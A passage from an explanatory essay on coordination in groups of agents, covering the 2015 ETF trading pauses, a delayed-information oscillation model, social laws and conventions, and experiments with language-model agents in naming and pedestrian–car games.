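Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. But nearly half of the shares these funds held started trading late on the New York Stock Exchange, so arbitrageurs had to guess what many funds were worth.

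The rules for reopening made matters worse. NYSE Arca, the exchange that lists many of these funds, reopened them by auction but limited how far the auction price could move from the last sale price. The limit was 5% for funds priced at $25 or less, 2% for those up to $50 and 1% for those above $50. NYSE Arca later concluded that these limits were too narrow, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2015).

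Suppose a fund holds shares worth $100, but panic selling has pushed the fund's price down to $80 and triggered a pause. With a 1% limit, the fund can reopen at no more than $80.80. If the band then lets the price rise by 5% before the next pause, trading stops again at $84.84.

| Pause | Price when trading stops | Highest reopening price | Highest price before the next pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80.00 | $80.80 | $84.84 |
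| 2 | $84.84 | $85.69 | $89.97 |
| 3 | $89.97 | $90.87 | $95.42 |
| 4 | $95.42 | $96.37 | Reaches $100 without a pause |

The fund needs four pauses, which take at least 20 minutes in total, to return to a price that every trader might already agree on, so in this example the rule meant to prevent a disorderly fall also delays the recovery.

The pauses were also partly a symptom of stress in the market. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, an SEC white paper by Gerig and Murphy, traces them to a surge in trading combined with a withdrawal of liquidity. Late openings can't be the whole explanation either, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 swung violently even though all the shares it held had opened on schedule.

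Business Recorder reports that the new rules prevented a repeat of the mass trade cancellations that followed the 2010 crash, but that the pauses may have slowed the recovery. ICI, the US fund industry's association, argues that the pauses worked and that the exchanges had failed to coordinate their reopening rules. ICI has an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than the funds, but NYSE Arca's own conclusion supports its argument. The SEC's 88-page research note does not take a side and, as *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* (Nadig, 2015) points out, contains no policy recommendations.

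The exchanges shared a rule for halting trading but not for resuming it. Feigh and colleagues noted a similar gap in research on adaptive automation, which neglects how to end an intervention. The exchanges later proposed a smoother way to find the reopening price. They had already cut unnecessary pauses by 75% by changing the price from which they calculate the band, according to InvestmentNews' *Stock exchanges heed lessons of Aug. 24, collaborate on fixes*.

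### Acting on old information

In 1989 Jeffrey Kephart, Tad Hogg and Bernardo Huberman, researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, published a model that shows how a group of sensible agents can become unstable without any outside shock. Each agent chooses between two resources, such as two computers that could run its job. A resource becomes less attractive as more agents use it, and the agents learn how crowded it is only after a delay. The model is

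df/dt = α(ρ(f(t − τ)) − f)

Here *f* is the fraction of agents using the first resource at time *t*, and df/dt is how fast that fraction changes. α is the rate at which agents reconsider their choice, so if α is 1 per minute, each agent reconsiders once a minute on average. τ is the delay in the agents' information, so f(t − τ) is the fraction an agent sees at time *t*. The function ρ gives the share of reconsidering agents who choose the first resource based on that old figure.

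The group is in equilibrium when ρ, the share that would choose the first resource, equals *f*, the share already using it. The steepness of the response at equilibrium, *k*, is the number of percentage points ρ falls when *f* rises by one percentage point.

Suppose the equilibrium is an even split and *k* is 2. If 60% of agents are using the first resource, only 30% of those who reconsider will choose it, so its share falls. When agents have fresh information, more of them choose the first resource again as it empties, and the group settles back at 50%. If the information is old, agents keep leaving because the reports still show 60%. The first resource ends up nearly empty, and once the reports show this, too many agents switch back.

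Whether these swings die away depends on the delay. Let *x* be the distance from equilibrium. For small disturbances the model becomes

dx/dt = −α[k x(t − τ) + x(t)]

At the borderline, a disturbance neither grows nor shrinks, so *x* follows a steady wave, cos(ωt), where ω is the speed of the oscillation. Putting this into the equation gives two conditions, cos(ωτ) = −1/k and ω = α√(k² − 1). Together they give the delay at which lasting oscillation starts:

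τ = arccos(−1/k) / (α√(k² − 1))

This works only if *k* is greater than 1. With a weaker response, the group settles no matter how old the information is. The table shows the results when agents reconsider once a minute on average.

| Steepness *k* | Delay at which oscillation starts | Length of one full swing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | Never | None |
| 1.5 | 2.06 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| 2 | 1.21 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
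| 3 | 0.68 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| 5 | 0.36 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

Agents that reconsider their choices more often need more recent information. If *k* is 2 and agents reconsider ten times a minute instead of once, the longest safe delay drops from 73 seconds to about 7. In the 1989 model, agents make random errors in judging which resource is better, and these errors soften the group's response. Making their judgement more accurate without shortening the delay raises *k* and can make a stable group oscillate.

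The formula shows when small disturbances stop dying away, but not how large the resulting oscillations become. In some versions of the model, long delays lead to chaos, in which usage fluctuates without repeating. Similar oscillations have also appeared in a more realistic simulation of air traffic management.

The Flash Crash fits this model only loosely. It did involve delayed information, since the fund's program reacted to the previous minute's volume and other traders may have reacted to prices that were 90 seconds old. But traders weren't choosing between two resources, and the price fell and recovered once instead of swinging back and forth. Drivers choosing between two bridges based on delayed traffic reports are a much better match.

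### Why it helps if agents differ

Oscillation requires many agents to move in the same direction at the same time. Hogg and Huberman (1991), in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, tried to prevent it by rewarding success. In their model, the number of agents following an effective strategy grows at the expense of the others. An almost uniform population became varied, and the chaos gave way in stages to a stable equilibrium. This is likely because agents that avoid the crowd receive the largest rewards while the crowd is swinging, so the rewards build up a minority that dampens the swings.

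The formula above shows why this minority helps. Suppose *k* is 2 and half of the agents start to ignore the reports and toss a coin instead. Only the other half still respond to crowding, so *k* for the whole group falls to 1, and no delay can cause lasting oscillation.

Such stability can make the result worse. If the best split is 70% to 30%, the coin-tossers cause the group to settle at 65% to 35% instead. Thomas and Sycara (1998), in *Heterogeneity, stability, and efficiency in distributed systems*, prove more generally that in an infinitely large group, giving agents different preferences shifts the equilibrium and guarantees a worse result. Giving them different switching costs leaves the equilibrium where it was, and in simulations this kept the group stable with nearly the best possible results under certain conditions. A switching cost makes an agent stay put unless the gain is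 large enough, much like the gap between two thresholds in adaptive automation.

Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, propose a stranger remedy, which is to misinform some of the agents so that they don't join the rush. This might work among programs that one company owns, but drivers who discovered that their traffic app was giving some of them false reports would probably stop using it, and the app would then lose its influence over the traffic.

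Rewards also take time to change behavior. A trader who buys when everyone else is selling may do very well, but the E-mini lost 5% in 13 minutes, too quickly for that success to attract many more such traders. A trading pause can work within that time because it doesn't require anyone to learn.

### Laws, conventions and social control

One way to keep a group of agents orderly is to change who they are. Another is to give them rules, which can come from a designer, from habit or from the agents' reactions to one another.

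Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied designed rules in a 1995 paper on social laws for artificial agents. A social law forbids certain actions in certain situations. Under a useful law, every agent can reach its goals whatever the others do, as long as they all obey it. Their main example is a group of robots moving around a square grid. One law sends them all along a single winding circuit that visits every square. If they all move at the same pace, they can't collide, and they don't have to negotiate or know where the others are going.

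This law makes journeys long. On a 10 by 10 grid, a robot may need 99 steps to reach an adjacent square, whereas a direct route between any two squares never takes more than 18. Shoham and Tennenholtz also describe a more elaborate law that allows much shorter journeys, provided there are few robots for the size of the grid.

Finding a good law is hard in general. If a law can allow or forbid each of four moves on each of 100 squares, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible laws, or more than 10¹²⁰. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Designers can still find good laws when the problem has a convenient structure, as the grid shows.

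A designer also needs control over all the agents. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Machina Sapiens Urge Rethinking Multi-Agent Paradigms in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that this is impractical when different organisations build and deploy their AI systems independently, as with cars from several manufacturers on the same road. They would rather have agents adjust their rules as they interact. One of their examples is a penalty for hoarding a shared resource, which an agent subtracts from its own objective. They describe how a set of rules *P* might approach an equilibrium *P\** with the equation

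dP/dt = −γ(P − P\*)

where γ is the speed of adjustment. As written, the equation always leads to the equilibrium, because agents respond to the present state of the rules. If their feedback is out of date by a time τ, the rules never settle once γτ exceeds π/2, or about 1.57. With γ at 1 per week, feedback that takes more than 11 days would be enough. Li and colleagues accept that rules may not converge, but rules that keep changing are a poor basis for coordination, because the other agents have to know what they are.

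Conventions can emerge without a designer. If two robots meet in a narrow aisle and both happen to keep right, each has a reason to keep right next time. The habit spreads because agents do better when they do what others do. But a group may settle on a poor convention and then find it hard to abandon, since an agent that changes alone does worse.

Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, has argued that neither designed laws nor spontaneous habits are enough, because agents also have to react when someone breaks a rule. He describes decentralised social control, in which ordinary members of a group watch one another and respond with approval, complaints, refusals to cooperate or damage to reputations. The table applies the three approaches to a warehouse shared by robots from several companies.

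| | Law designed in advance | Emergent convention | Decentralised social control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps robots to the right | Every robot has the rule in its program | Keeping right has worked before | Robots report one that keeps left, and others stop giving way to it |
| What it requires | Authority over every company's robots | Many encounters and stable conditions | Robots that can recognise each other and judge what happened |
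| How it can fail | The designer overlooks a situation | The group settles on a bad habit | Robots punish the wrong one, or retaliate |

Laws, conventions and control work best together. On the *Palau*, the Navy's procedures were the law, the sailors developed a convention for dividing up the calculations, and colleagues close enough to see each other's work provided the control. In 2015, the US stock market had a law for pausing trading but no agreed law for reopening, and five or ten minutes of trading were too short for a convention to develop.

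Conventions make agents more alike, whereas Hogg and Huberman's remedy makes them more different. There is evidence for both approaches. In *Beyond Goal-Rationality*, Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis simulated agents that pursued individual goals in a shared world without knowing that the others existed, and got in one another's way. Agents that sometimes acted like the rest of the population behaved less erratically than agents that always took the most effective action for their own goal. In *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, Wong, Lim and Gao (2005) studied agents that compete for resources in a game that rewards being in the minority. Giving these agents different initial preferences reduced harmful behaviour by the group.

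The two results concern different problems. Imitation helps drivers agree on which side of the road to use, but it causes a jam when they need to spread out over the available bridges. A designer should therefore work out whether agents benefit from matching each other before trying to make them more alike.

### Groups of language models

Researchers can now test these ideas on agents that weren't built for a particular game. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli published an experiment in *Science Advances* with groups of at least 24 language-model agents. The researchers repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on one name. Groups also tended towards particular names even when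 individual agents had shown no preference for them, and a large enough minority that always used another name could get the rest to adopt it.

The experiment shows that a convention can emerge among language models without central direction. This is an easy case because every agent gains from matching and does equally well with any name. Merging traffic is harder because one vehicle has to let the other go first.

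De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, had language models help design a rule for their own group's decisions. Three agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, each with its own specialism, such as security or cost. They judged six proposals for protocols that let a network of computers agree even if almost a third of the computers are faulty. Letting any agent veto a proposal risked deadlock, while adding up scores meant that enough support could outweigh even a serious objection. The agents designed a rule between these extremes, which preserved certain objections and accepted two of the six proposals. After one revision, which had to pass checks against fixed requirements, the rule accepted three.

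The researchers ran this once, and they emphasise that it shows only that such a revision is possible. The number of acceptances is also a poor measure of a decision rule, because a rule that accepted everything would get a perfect score. A better test would include some proposals with known faults and count how many each rule accepted. The fixed requirements are the more useful part of the design, since they let a group change its own rules but not remove the safeguards.

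### Teaching a model when to give way

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, studied a case in which one party does have to go second. In their computer game, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and their paths cross. Both players start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. The first to cross gains 50 points. In a collision, the driver ends up with −100 points and the pedestrian with −150. A round lasts about six seconds, so the players have to work out who goes first by watching each other's movements.

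The researchers recorded 3,456 rounds played by 96 people in groups of three. In each round, two people played each other and the third played a simple program, but players didn't know whether their opponent was a person or the program. The researchers compared good rounds with bad ones and found three regularities.

In good rounds, it soon became clear who would cross first. The researchers measured this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

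h = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the pᵢ are the probabilities of the three outcomes: pedestrian first, car first or collision. If all three are equally likely, *h* is about 1.58. If one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, it falls to about 0.57. In the best rounds *h* dropped quickly, while in collisions it stayed high until almost the end.

The players in good rounds also had complementary attitudes. The researchers used each player's movements to estimate how much weight the player gave to the other's progress, from 0° (none) to 90° (complete altruism). The two angles added up to about 90° when one player pressed on and the other gave way. The total was lower when both raced and higher when both held back. Finally, the player with the better starting position or speed usually went first.

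Five language models played the game badly when their instructions only described it. The researchers replaced one player with a model in 6,924 recorded moments and calculated the likely outcome over the next two seconds. DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama models made collisions more likely than people had, but were no more likely to cross first. A GPT model avoided collisions but gave way too often. Adding the three regularities to the instructions improved the balance between safety and speed in all five.

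Language models respond too slowly to play in real time, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to copy DeepSeek's decisions and had people play against these programs. The table gives the combined score of both players, scaled so that the version with all three regularities scores 100.

| Players | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Person and program, with the three regularities | 100 |
| Person and program, with an instruction to put avoiding collisions first | 89 |
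| Two people, from the original recordings | 70 |
| Person and program, with an instruction to infer the other's intention | 66 |
| Person and program, with a description of the game only | About 25 |

The improvement over the plain description is almost fourfold, but most of that came from a simple instruction to be careful. The norms added a further 12%. People averaged 68 points each against the norm-based program, their highest score against any version, so the program didn't succeed at their expense.

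The 43% advantage over pairs of people needs more caution because the human pairs came from the earlier recordings, not the same session. The researchers also paid these people according to their final ranking. A player who cares about rank may risk a collision to stop someone else from gaining 50 points, which would lower the human scores. Pedestrians and drivers who don't compete for a prize might coordinate better.

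Programs that imitated only the best human rounds did worse than programs that also learned from poorer ones, probably because they had never seen anyone recover from a bad start. When copies of the same program played each other, they scored much better if they took account of which one had the advantage. Identical agents can both press on and collide, or both give way and wait. A difference in position lets them choose different actions, as transponder addresses do for two TCAS units.

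### From simulated societies to real ones

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce an outcome, but not that the mechanism operated on a particular day. Aldrich and colleagues built a simulated market in which a large sale causes a crash without any news. The risk depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower ones who trade on what companies are worth. They say this explanation fits the data, but that others could too. Nobody can rerun 6 May 2010 without the fund's program, and the firms involved keep their programs secret.

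The delay model is easier to test, because its predictions would be unlikely to come true by luck if the model were wrong. For two bridges, researchers could measure how old the traffic reports are, how often drivers check them and how many drivers switch bridges when the reported difference in traffic grows. The formula would predict whether the traffic oscillates and how long each swing lasts. If it predicted four-minute swings and the real ones lasted forty minutes, something else would be causing them.

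Groups of language models are weaker evidence about groups of people. Twenty-four copies of one model have the same training, so their agreement resembles one person's habits more than a consensus among strangers. The models were also trained on a great deal of text about human conventions and may be repeating them. However, such experiments come close to directly testing the groups of AI agents that companies deploy. The main doubt there is whether the experimental task resembles the agents' real work.

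People can also change the rules they trade under. After August 2015, fund managers wrote to the SEC and the exchanges rewrote their rules, but the agents in the delay model can't do anything similar. A simulated society with fixed rules can therefore predict a market well over the next ten minutes but poorly over the next ten years.

Yang and colleagues' study is better evidence about behavior on the street than most because people played against the programs. Its finding that explicit norms help is more likely to hold there than its exact figures, which depend on the penalties in a six-second keyboard game. Real pedestrians risk injury rather than the loss of 150 points, and they can make eye contact with drivers, so the next step would be a trial with real vehicles on a closed track.
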